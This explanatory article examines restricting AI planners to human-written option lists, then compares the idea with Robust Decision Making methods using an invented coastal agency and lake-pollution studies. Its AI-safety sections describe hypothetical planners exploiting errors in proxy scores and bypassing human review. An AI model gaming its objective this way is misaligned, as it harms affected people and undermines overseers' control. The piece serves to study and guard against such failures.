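# Limiting AI planners to options written by people as a safety strategy

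## What does it mean to limit an AI to options that people wrote?

An AI planner is a system that compares courses of action and recommends or carries out one of them. One proposal for making powerful planners safer is to have people write a finite list of options and require the planner to choose from it. The planner may use everything it knows to evaluate each option, but it cannot add new ones.

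Limiting an AI planner to options that people wrote is meant to reduce the danger from errors in how it scores plans. A planner needs a score to compare plans, and any score that people can compute only approximates what they want. A system that searches an enormous number of plans for the highest score may choose one that scores well because of a mistake in the scoring. A short list written by people contains far fewer such plans, but it also excludes every good plan that nobody thought of. The case for the limit therefore depends on how much danger it removes and how much benefit is lost.

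### A coastal agency and its list

Suppose that a public agency looks after a low-lying coast, with a town behind an ageing sea wall. The agency is invented, though the choice it faces is an ordinary one. Its engineers write down what it could do and ask an AI to choose:

- raise the existing wall by one metre along its whole length;
- build a movable barrier across the river mouth;
- restore the salt marsh in front of the wall, so that it breaks the waves;
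- restore the marsh, raise only the weakest third of the wall, and decide in 2045 whether to go higher;
- flood-proof the buildings in the lowest streets;
- buy out the owners in the lowest streets and let that land flood;
- keep the wall as it is and spend the money on pumps, warnings and evacuation routes;
- choose none of these and return the question to the agency.

Each line is an option, meaning a course of action that the planner can choose, and the eight lines together are the option list. The last line is the null option, which lets the planner turn down all the others. Without it, the planner would have to return a plan even if every plan were bad. The null option is a limited safeguard, because a planner that maximizes a score returns it only when it scores highest, so somebody at the agency has to decide what score "none of these" should get. Choosing it can also do harm on this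 coast, because the old wall stays while the sea keeps rising.

### The score, and how it fails

The agency wants the town to be safe, pleasant to live in and solvent. Nobody can compute that, so the agency has the planner maximize a proxy objective, a measurable score that only approximates what people want. The score is the monetary value of the flood damage a plan would avoid over fifty years, minus the plan's cost. A computer simulation of the coast estimates both.

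*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes M, the measurable proxy, from V, the evaluation that people care about. M and V may well be correlated in the cases people have seen, but the plan with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. Among the plans that engineers usually draw up for a coast, M and V probably rise together, since stronger defences avoid more damage. But the agency's simulation measures damage in money, and only inside the area it maps. An embankment that diverted the storm surge to the neighbouring town, just outside that area, would score very well. So would a scheme that drove down property prices before the first storm, because less value would be left to damage.

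Goodhart's law is the name for this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines strongly optimize it. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later generalized this into the version most people quote, that a measure stops measuring well once it is made into a target. For example, a school exam mark is a fair guide to what a pupil knows until the teacher spends the year drilling past papers, after which marks rise faster than knowledge. AI developers have the same trouble with benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. When the test questions turn up in a model's training data, or developers report only their good results, the score increasingly measures the effort that went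 into raising it.

How hard the planner searches also matters. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) includes a small model of this effect in scientific practice. A researcher tries K variants of a method and reports only the best result. Even if no variant is better than another, the reported gain is the largest of K random draws, and its typical size grows with K. Similarly, the more plans a planner scores, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its value. A capable planner would do worse than this model suggests because it seeks out high-scoring plans instead of drawing plans at random. Extreme optimization means searching so many plans for the highest score that the winner is likely to exploit errors in the proxy objective.

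Optimizing a proxy does not always end badly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses the training of AI models, where the search runs over a model's internal parameters rather than over plans, but the selection problem is much the same. The outcome there depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large real successes. As large errors become relatively more common, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers first falls towards zero, making further optimization useless, and then turns negative, making it harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the environment and the feasible choices, the last of which an option list changes.

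A formal argument also supports having some limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. It also proves that, however few bits people supply, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the present level of performance. The constraint in that theorem weakens the agent's maximizing by an adjustable amount, rather than restricting the agent to a written list. The result therefore supports limiting optimization in general but doesn't show whether lists are a good way to do it.

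### The proposal, exactly

Write O for all the courses of action open to the planner and L for the option list. An unlimited planner and a limited one then return, respectively,

$$\underset{o \in O}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}[M \mid o] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underset{o \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}[M \mid o].$$

The proxy, the simulation and the planner's intelligence are the same in both cases. The only difference is the set under the "max", which has too many candidates to count in the first case and eight in the second.

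The candidates also come from a different source, which probably matters at least as much as their number. The agency's engineers wrote their plans to protect the town, without looking for the edge of the simulated map, so if an error in the proxy favours one of their plans, it does so by accident. A list of eight plans found by a hostile search would be just as short but would give no protection.

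A plan written by a person can still happen to exploit an error in the simulation. Raising the wall by a metre might push water towards the neighbours, and if the simulation misses this, the planner will count the plan as a success. Limiting the planner to human-written options restricts its search for such errors, but doesn't correct the proxy or remove bad plans from the list.

Strictly applied, the limit also means that the planner returns only the number of an entry. If it adds a five-page justification, officials at the agency will be reading text that no person wrote, and that text could influence what they do next.

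### Where the idea comes from

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, stated the idea almost in passing in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (October 2015). The note is about "reduced impact" AI, which its designers train to leave the world much as it would have been without the AI. For that purpose, the AI's output has to be something that another source could credibly have produced. Armstrong had earlier suggested a simulated human brain (a whole brain emulation, or "WBE") as the other source, and the note replaces it with simpler ones. For example, if the question is which of a thousand stocks will rise most in a year, the other source can be a random choice, which gives each stock a known one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked.

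In a later edit, Armstrong added three sentences suggesting that online users could submit answers to a question and the AI would select the best one. If the AI was off, an answer would be selected at random instead. The random selection mattered for Armstrong's purpose because any answer the AI chose could also have been picked by chance. The note does not mention Goodhart's law.

In a comment underneath, Ryan Carey called this "multiple choice AI (with human-suggested options)" and described it as "the most obvious option for avoiding unhumanlike behaviour". Carey also sketched a version in which the AI would search the whole space of solutions and then take the nearest entry in a finite set, much as one can solve a problem in fractions and round to whole numbers. There is some reason to distrust that version, because if the free search ends at the embankment that floods the neighbours,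 the nearest entry on the agency's list may be the one that comes closest to doing the same. Scoring each entry separately avoids this problem.

The same comment reported that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected a more elaborate mixture of imitation and optimization to work better. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this scheme. In a direct reply to Armstrong, Christiano proposed randomized checks that would penalize the AI whenever an evaluator could tell its output from a person's. Christiano wrote that one advantage was that nobody would have to restrict themselves to "what are essentially multiple-choice questions".

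### Four settings that change the effect

Armstrong's three sentences leave many details open, including who writes the list. The agency's engineers are accountable for the plans they propose. An open call on the internet would bring in more plans and stranger ones, some from people with something to gain. A firm that builds barriers could study the agency's formula and write a plan that scores well on it. The firm would then be targeting the errors in the proxy, and the list would lose much of what made it safer than a search.

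The level of detail matters because a short entry leaves many choices open. "Build a movable barrier across the river mouth" covers thousands of possible barriers. If human engineers design the barrier afterwards, the planner has only chosen among eight options. If the planner designs it, the planner also decides every detail that the entry left open, and no list limits those decisions. Full drawings would settle the details in advance, but they take months to prepare, so a list of fully detailed plans is likely to be very short.

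How much a list limits a planner also depends on how often the planner chooses from it. One choice from eight entries has eight possible results, but ten yearly choices from the same list allow more than a billion sequences. Most of these are nonsensical, and nobody has read through them in advance. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the general point that a pair of answers from a list can be dangerous even if every answer on the list is safe by itself.

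Finally, someone or something has to carry out the choice. If the planner only recommends, officials can refuse a plan that looks strange. If the agency connects the planner directly to its contracts, gates and pumps, officials lose that check. An agency might still do this for speed, since a storm barrier may have to close within hours. A participant in Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a prize competition for questions to put to question-answering AIs, described two otherwise similar designs, one whose output drove machinery directly so that the system could act faster, and one that kept a person in the loop.

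All four settings assume that people write the options and the AI judges them. The reverse arrangement, in which an AI draws up a few plans and people choose among them, gives a different kind of protection. The agency would again see a short list, but the AI could have selected each plan through a vast search, and all of them could include the embankment in a form the agency doesn't notice.

### What has happened since 2015

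Very little work has been done on the complete proposal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper comes closest to a formal treatment. It covers the "low-bandwidth oracle", a question-answering AI that can only return an answer from a fixed list, and it allows for a blank answer, which works as a null option. In one example, which is close to the agency's problem, the AI picks which of several listed research projects to fund. In the paper's only experiment, a small neural network predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, but this tests a different design, in which the AI is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

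The plainest statement of the idea came from "Consequentialist", an entry in the 2019 *Contest* thread. It proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to pick the course of action with the best consequences from a list that people had generated. People would carry out the choice, and judges would later reward the oracle according to how well things had gone. The entrant remarked that this more or less covered all their other suggestions for the design. When Armstrong announced the *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020, the prize for low-bandwidth oracles was shared by an entry on predicting crime and one on criticizing plans, both narrower uses of a fixed list. That is weak evidence against the general idea, since the contest asked for interesting new questions and "Consequentialist" offered a template for all questions. However, the proposal did not start a line of research either.

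A newer, related method doesn't require people to write the options. In *how to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer suggests accepting an answer only if it falls within a randomly chosen subset of all possible outputs. The subset should be small enough that it probably contains nothing dangerous, but large enough to contain something satisfactory. This works only if dangerous outputs are much rarer than satisfactory ones, and Fischer leaves open how to choose the subset's size in practice.

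Engineers have adopted only the enforcement rule. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, holds that safe autonomy begins with formally defining the available actions, such as restarting a service or switching to a backup. In the robotics project *GUIDER 2.0* (2026), the software that generates training data accepts a language model's choice only if it is among the simulator's current candidates. So a rule against leaving the list is practical to enforce. However, each option in these systems is a single small step, and a long series of permitted steps can form a plan that nobody wrote.

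As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the full arrangement, in which a capable AI chooses among whole plans that people wrote, so most of the evidence on how it would perform has to come from neighbouring fields. The closest is decision analysis. People there used methods such as RAND's Robust Decision Making to compare short lists of written strategies across many simulated futures, well before anyone proposed limiting an AI to such a list as a safeguard.

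## How do planners under deep uncertainty use short lists of strategies?

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for choosing a plan when nobody can forecast its results with confidence. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it around 2000. Analysts take a few proposed strategies, simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and help people improve it.

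Robust decision making (RDM) resembles the proposal to limit an AI planner to an option list, because people usually supply the strategies and a computer evaluates them. Unlike the AI proposal, RDM has been used in practice, in fields such as water supply, energy and flood defence. But its developers wanted to protect against bad forecasts, not to stop a powerful optimizer from exploiting errors in the score it maximizes, so that experience is relevant to only part of the AI proposal.

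### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. A car insurer, by contrast, can put a probability on its losses because its records show roughly how many drivers will crash next year, even though it does not know which ones.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical paper on such methods, gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 project, whose planners had to reinforce the river wall through central London to last a century. Historic districts could flood if the wall was too low, but building it too high would waste billions of pounds. The planners could not determine the right height from climate models, which do not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead.

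Deep uncertainty can be more or less severe, as the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad explain in *Tough enough?* (2022). People may be able to list the plausible futures but not rank them by likelihood, or, worse, they may know only that they cannot list them. Simulation helps mostly in the first case, because an analyst has to describe a future before simulating it. People can also fail to think of a possible action, and simulating the plans they did think of will not reveal the missing one.

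*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, describes sensitivity analysis as the usual response to deep uncertainty. Analysts change an uncertain number, or swap one model for another, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Robust decision making (RDM) does this on a much larger scale and focuses on the decision.

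That emphasis grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations, which Robert Lempert, who led much of RDM's development, recounts in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019). When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying the models were for "insight". Lempert thinks the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a simulation that could not predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to send.

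### The steps of an RDM analysis

Analysts using Robust Decision Making (RDM) start with a plan and look for the futures that would make it fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward". In a conventional analysis, people first agree on a forecast and then work out the best action for it. That works well when the forecast is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

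The work begins with the people who have a stake in the decision. On the invented coast from the previous section, these would include residents, engineers and local businesses. Together they write down:

- the uncertainties outside the agency's control, such as sea-level rise and building costs;
- the levers it can pull, such as walls, marshes and buyouts;
- the relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer simulation;
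- the measures by which they will judge the results.

Planners can compare the strategies on several measures, so they do not have to use avoided damage as a proxy for everything people care about. But if nobody involved in the planning represents a neighbouring town, all the measures may omit that town's interests.

Analysts then simulate every proposed strategy in every future. The strategies may come from public debate, from an agency's existing plan or from an optimization program. Short written lists remain common. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that regret-based studies of energy transitions typically evaluate strategies that somebody defined in advance.

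In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water utility in Southern California, wrote a long-range plan that relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent. The plan did not consider climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues describe how RAND later tested it in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

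To find out why, the analysts used scenario discovery, a technique in which statistical software looks for a simple description of the failures. Six factors were uncertain, but only a combination of three, each of which did little harm alone, produced the high costs. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported water more severely than expected.

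The agency could now revise the plan to address a specific weakness. RAND compared the original with six alternatives. One kept the same early investments but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between expected supply and demand had grown too large. That change alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. A plan with every proposed early improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but it was harder to carry out. After weighing the two plans, the managers chose the five-yearly check together with more recycling and storage for dry years, which left 25 failures.

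These figures count simulated futures, so they don't show how the plan has performed in practice. Running a simulation 200 times also doesn't correct an error that is present in every run, as there would be if the agency's model left out an important cost.

### Four climate policies in 1,611 futures

Lempert's chapter describes an early study that is closer to a choice from a fixed list. In it, Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidize low-emission technology. The list had four strategies: neither policy, the tax alone, the subsidy alone, or both. People chose these four, and a computer then set the details of the tax and subsidy to maximize economic output in an average future.

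Both policies included rules for when they would change. The tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a large enough market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years.

The simulation contained many producers who chose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions, and who learned about new technologies by trying them or asking others. It had thirty uncertain inputs. The researchers used a computer to search for the most varied combinations of inputs that still fitted the economic evidence, and found 1,611 futures. All reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the past did little to narrow the range of future emissions.

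The tax alone and the combined policy consistently beat the other two strategies. The tax alone did best in futures where new technology would spread easily without help and climate change would do little damage, and the combined policy did best elsewhere. The combined policy was only a little worse than the tax alone in the first kind of future and much better in the rest, so it was the safer choice for anyone unsure which kind to expect.

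The analysis had focused on a handful of the thirty inputs. As a final check, the researchers had a computer search the remaining inputs for a future that would overturn the conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none. That is a tougher test than most policy studies face, though it could only find counterexamples that the model could produce. The study also tested only the four strategies on its list, so its 1,611 futures couldn't show whether another policy, such as a ban on new coal plants, would have beaten them all.

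### The coastal agency's table

Suppose the coastal agency narrows its list to three of its original entries: raising the whole wall (A), restoring the salt marsh (B), and the mixed plan that puts off part of the decision until 2045 (C). It simulates each under four amounts of sea-level rise. The net benefits below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

| Strategy | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Extreme rise | Expected value | Largest regret | Futures with at least 50 |
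|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole wall | 40 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 44.5 | 40 | 2 of 4 |
| B: marsh | 70 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 65.25 | 35 | 2 of 4 |
| C: marsh, part of the wall, decide in 2045 | 60 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 60.4 | 10 | 4 of 4 |

The wall is a poor investment if the sea barely rises, an excellent one if the rise is high, and nearly useless if the water comes over the top. The marsh is cheap and works well until the sea submerges it. Strategy C is the best of the three only in the extreme future, but in the other futures it does almost as well as the best strategy.

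The expected values assume odds of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 for the four futures. For the marsh the sum is

$$0.70 \times 70 + 0.20 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 45 + 0.05 \times 20 = 65.25,$$

which makes it the winner. A planner that trusted these odds and maximized expected value would return B.

Regret requires no odds. In a given future, it is the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best listed strategy would have achieved. If $u_{ij}$ is the net benefit of strategy $i$ in future $j$, then

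$$\text{regret}_{ij} = \max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij}.$$

Under a high rise, for example, the wall would earn 80 and the marsh 45, so choosing the marsh has a regret of 35. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced this measure in 1951, along with the rule of choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that strategy is C, whose largest regret is 10.

Robust satisficing also selects C. It favors the strategy that is good enough in the widest range of futures over the one that is best in expectation. If the agency counts a net benefit of at least 50 as good enough, C qualifies in all four futures, while A and B qualify in two each. RDM analysts often combine satisficing with regret by looking for a strategy whose regret stays below some limit in as many futures as possible. This still compares each strategy with the alternatives but puts less weight on the single worst case than Savage's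 rule does.

If the odds are right, C's expected value is 4.85 lower than B's. The odds may well be wrong, so the agency can work out how large an error would change that ranking. The high and extreme futures together have a 10 per cent chance. If that chance rises to about 23 per cent, with the other proportions unchanged, C overtakes B on expected value as well. The engineers may never agree on an exact forecast, but they may be able to agree on whether the chance of a large rise is above or below 23 per cent.

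The choice of rule can matter a great deal in real policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of a climate-economy model, computed the best emissions policy for each version, and tested every policy in all 100. The policy whose worst-case regret was smallest reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximized the expected result, with all versions treated as equally likely, took nearly thirty years longer.

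The gap arose because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting too little by the same amount. Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret also gave a date of 2050, so the result did not depend on looking only at the worst case. Both approaches used the same models, so even with a good option list, somebody still has to tell the planner which rule to apply.

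### Where RDM and the AI proposal part ways

Planners using RDM change their list of strategies as they learn. In the California case, most of the improvement came from plans that the managers and analysts drew up after they had seen how the original failed. If they had only been able to choose the 2005 plan, even the best possible evaluation would have left the agency with 120 failures or no plan. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* treats this combination of searching for options and choosing among them as characteristic of RDM. Planners repeat the cycle until the improvements become too small or the analysis too expensive.

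In the AI proposal, people finish the list before the planner chooses from it. If the planner could rewrite the options after seeing their scores, it would be searching for high-scoring plans again, and the list would no longer limit it. People could rewrite the options themselves between rounds, as the California managers did, but they would then be responding to the planner's scores, including any errors in them. RDM's successes are therefore evidence for written lists that people keep revising, and much weaker evidence for a list that stays fixed.

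The other difference is that in RDM, people decide. The computer helps them deliberate, and Lempert explicitly rejects using it to recommend a ranking of strategies. The California managers accepted a plan with 25 failures because the plan with almost none looked too hard to carry out, which the count of failures did not reflect. If a planner's choice takes effect without review, people have no chance to make such a judgement.

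RDM analysts also keep their lists short because people have to understand the strategies and argue about them. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* warns that too many options can overload decision-makers. Researchers in this field had no need to ask whether a short list also makes a powerful optimizer safer.

### Does robust satisficing hide a probability assumption?

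Robust satisficing appeals to people who distrust their own forecasts. A policy that is best under one set of odds may be terrible under others that the evidence doesn't rule out, so it seems unwise to rely entirely on a best guess. The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view on climate policy, and advises people to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad take robust satisficing seriously but raise two challenges to it.

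The first objection is that choosing the strategy that is good enough in the "widest range" of futures may depend on the probabilities this method is supposed to avoid. Planners have to measure how wide each range is. The simplest way is to count futures, but counting gives each future the same weight, much as if all were equally likely.

The coastal table shows the problem if the agency raises its threshold from 50 to 61. The marsh then passes under a low and a medium rise, and strategy C passes under a medium and a high rise, so they tie at two futures each. An analyst can break this tie without anything about the coast changing. If the analyst splits the low-rise future into two slightly different versions, the marsh wins because it passes in three futures out of five, and if the analyst splits the high-rise future instead, C wins.

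One possible reply is to count sets of odds instead of futures. The agency could collect every set of odds that the evidence allows and count those under which a strategy's expected value is good enough. But this seems to require a second layer of probabilities, over the sets of odds, and Savage objected that the two layers reduce to a single set of odds. If one expert puts the chance of an extreme rise at 5 per cent, another puts it at 25 per cent, and the agency thinks each is equally likely to be right, then the agency believes that the chance is 15 per cent.

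Mogensen and Thorstad answer that this assumes one of the experts is right. A probability is spread over possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact figure, no set of odds is the correct one, so a measure of how many sets favour a strategy is not a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, because people who work on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The answer fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen.

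The challenge therefore seems to succeed against much of ordinary practice, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. At the original threshold of 50, strategy C passes in every future, so it ranks first however the agency weights those futures. The weights matter when every strategy fails in at least one future. Analysts can then map which strategy performs best under which probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did. Someone must still judge how likely the futures are, but the map shows how the choice of strategy depends on that judgement.

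### Why settle for good enough?

In their other challenge, Mogensen and Thorstad grant that robustness matters but ask why anyone should pair it with a "good enough" standard. The agency could instead choose the strategy that is best in the largest number of futures. This rule is a simple form of the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s and which partly inspired RDM. On the coast, the agency would then choose the marsh, which is best under both a low and a medium rise.

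The agency has already evaluated all three strategies and can compare them side by side, so the most familiar defence of settling for good enough doesn't apply. That defence, from the economist Herbert Simon, is that someone who examines options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence of robust satisficing in voting theory. They treat each set of odds as a voter, and the same reasoning works if each future is a voter. Choosing the strategy that is best most often is like an election in which each voter picks one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

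A well-known weakness of single-favourite elections is that similar options can split the vote. In one example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, and the mix would still win.

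This matters for option lists because whoever writes a list decides how finely to divide it. Suppose the coastal agency lists two kinds of marsh restoration, one slightly better under a low rise and the other slightly better under a medium rise. Each is now best in only one future, so marsh restoration loses its lead without any new evidence against it. With a fixed threshold of 50, strategy C passes in all four futures however the agency divides the list.

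The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject defining "good enough" by regret, as RDM does, because adding an option can change every strategy's regret. RDM's developers defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want a choice that will not look foolish later beside the available alternatives. But regret can also fail to register disasters. If an extreme rise destroyed the town whatever the agency did, every strategy would have zero regret in that future, even though all of them would fall short of a fixed threshold.

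The defence is incomplete, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but still worse than a method that uses no threshold. Someone also has to set the threshold, and the result can depend on it. If the coastal agency demanded a net benefit of 65, the marsh would pass in two futures and each of the other strategies would pass in one, so the marsh would win.

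These methods also have a more practical justification. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* accepts that the right choice may be the one with the highest expected value, but argues that calculating expected values is often a bad way to find it. A full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem takes more resources than most institutions have, and it may fit scarce data so closely that it predicts badly. A capable AI planner could build such models easily, which would weaken the first objection, but scarce data would still be a problem for it.

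There is little direct evidence that RDM leads to better decisions. Researchers have studied how people use and perceive its tools, and Lempert himself calls for much more evaluation. The results of plans that run for decades are mostly not known yet, so Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for robust satisficing has to rest largely on argument.

The word "satisficing" can also mislead readers about how much the rule limits optimization. A planner that follows the rule accepts an adequate result in each future, but it still looks for the strategy that gives adequate results in the most futures. This is harmless when the list has three strategies. If a computer searched millions of strategies this way, the number of futures with adequate results would become a proxy objective like any other, and a strategy could win because of errors in the simulation.

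## What changed when computers searched for the strategies instead?

Many-objective Robust Decision Making is a version of RDM in which a computer program produces the strategies that analysts then test. Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, including Robert Lempert, introduced it in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (2013). It keeps RDM's simulations and tests but does not rely on people to write the strategies, which makes it the closest existing comparison for the AI proposal.

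In these studies, automated search found robust strategies when it considered many futures or several objectives. When it maximized one score in a simplified model, the strategy it chose failed badly in a fuller model. However, most of the studies compare one kind of search with another, so they offer little evidence about how a list written by people would have done.

### Why a starting list is hard to write

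RDM needs promising strategies from the start. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) note in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* that these can be hard to supply when objectives conflict. The coastal agency's engineers could list walls of several heights if it cared only about flood damage, but if it also cares about cost, the harbour and the beach, it needs plans that make different trade-offs, and nobody knows which trade-offs are possible before simulating the plans.

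Limits on staff, computing and time also meant that public agencies usually considered few alternatives, according to *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981).

In a water-planning project in the east of England, planners working with four utilities had fifteen possible schemes: two reservoirs, an underground storage scheme, two transfers from an existing reservoir, five water-reuse plants and five desalination plants. Each could supply several areas at different capacities, so the planners had 38 separate decisions to make. Even if every decision were a yes or no, there would be about 275 billion possible plans.

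*Using Many-Objective Optimization and Robust Decision Making* (2015), a conference abstract on the project, describes a program that searched these combinations for plans that did well on five objectives across twelve futures. The utilities helped pick four of the plans, which the analysts then tested in a wider range of futures. The most balanced plan did significantly better than the baseline strategy on every measure, at moderate cost.

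The AI question needs direct comparisons like this one, but the evidence is thin. The abstract gives no figures and does not explain where the baseline came from, so it could have been a carefully written plan or simply business as usual. The program also worked with schemes that planners had already defined, so the result suggests that a computer can combine familiar parts into a better plan, but not that it can invent one from nothing.

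### A lake with a tipping point

Researchers often test these methods on an imaginary town beside a shallow lake. The town decides how much phosphorus its farms and factories may release. Releasing more brings in more money, but beyond a threshold the lake becomes eutrophic, meaning so overloaded with nutrients that it cannot recover unless people intervene. In the version that Bartholomew and Kwakkel use, pollution changes from one year to the next as follows:

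$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the pollution in the lake, $a_t$ is the town's release, $Y_t$ is a random natural inflow, and $b$ is the share of the pollution that the lake loses each year. The fraction is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment, and $q$ sets how sharply this return increases. The return is tiny in a clean lake and grows quickly as pollution builds up, which creates the tipping point.

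Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, used a similar lake to compare three ways of posing the problem to a search program:

- maximize the town's economic benefit, with no uncertainty about the natural inflow;
- maximize the expected economic benefit, with a random inflow;
- pursue five objectives at once, namely the overall benefit, the benefit to people now, the benefit to people later, low phosphorus, and reliability in keeping the lake below the threshold.

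The program was an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its better candidates. Because it had five objectives, it returned a Pareto set of 399 strategies rather than a single winner. No strategy in the set can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

The researchers then ran all 401 strategies through 10,000 simulations with random inflows. The strategy from the search without uncertainty scored 11 per cent on reliability. The one that maximized expected benefit scored 98 per cent, and the other 399 scored between 99 and 100 per cent. The first strategy probably failed because any safety margin looks like wasted income when inflows are known exactly. Finding it took no great intelligence, and it is a small, measured example of a strategy that wins in a simplified model and fails in a fuller one.

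In a harder test, Singh and colleagues ran 90,000 simulations that varied the average and spread of the natural inflow. In the 30,000 with the highest average inflow, the strategy that maximized expected benefit pushed the lake over the threshold within twenty years every time. So did a strategy that heavily favored economic benefit, taken from the set of 399. A compromise strategy, selected because its worst result on any objective was as good as possible, failed in only 2 of the 90,000 simulations.

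The same program found the compromise and the failures, so searching doesn't inevitably produce fragile strategies. Much of the difference came from what the program was told to maximize and which of its results were chosen. However, the strategies closest to the compromise had only low or medium robustness, and the researchers warn against assuming that strategies similar to a robust one are also robust. A sound entry on an option list could therefore become a bad plan when someone fills in its details slightly differently.

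### Searching in one future or in many

Kasprzyk's original method searches for strategies in a single reference future, where every uncertain number takes its default value, and then tests the results in many other futures. Eker and Kwakkel (2017) point out in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that a strategy that is slightly worse in the reference future but more robust overall may not make it through the search, in which case it is never tested in the other futures.

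In the coastal agency's table, for example, a program that maximized net benefit only for a low rise would choose the marsh and discard plan C, the more robust mix.

One remedy, which Watson and Kasprzyk proposed in 2017, is to repeat the search in several futures, including some where the first results did badly. Eker and Kwakkel added a systematic way to choose those futures. They simulated 2,500 cases for the lake, kept the 206 in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range, and compared about 72 million groups of four to find the most varied. Searching in those four futures produced many strategies more robust than those from the reference future, except on peak pollution.

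Eker and Kwakkel then repeated the exercise with four futures picked at random, and the results were about as good. So the benefit on this lake seems to have come more from searching in several futures than from choosing them cleverly.

Many-objective robust optimization goes further by making robustness itself the proxy objective. The program simulates each candidate in a sample of futures, gives it a robustness score for each objective, and searches for the highest scores.

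### Three searches on the same lake

Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared the three methods directly. The town wanted low peak pollution, high economic benefit, high reliability and few abrupt changes from year to year. Five numbers were uncertain: how fast the lake naturally loses pollution, how much pollution its sediment recycles, the average and spread of the natural inflow, and the rate at which the town discounts future income. The single-future search used a reference future in which the lake lost 42 per cent of its pollution each year, close to the top of the plausible range of 10 to 45 per cent.

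The policies came in three forms. A fixed schedule set every release in advance. A yearly rule set the next release based on the current state of the lake. A ten-yearly rule did the same but could adjust only once a decade, which is closer to how real agencies work.

One method searched for strategies using only the reference future, the next added four difficult futures, and robust optimization used a sample of 50 futures. The researchers then tested every resulting strategy in the same 10,000 futures. For each objective, they calculated the share of futures in which the strategy met a threshold, such as a reliability of at least 80 per cent. They call this share the domain criterion, although it doesn't measure how often a strategy is the best one.

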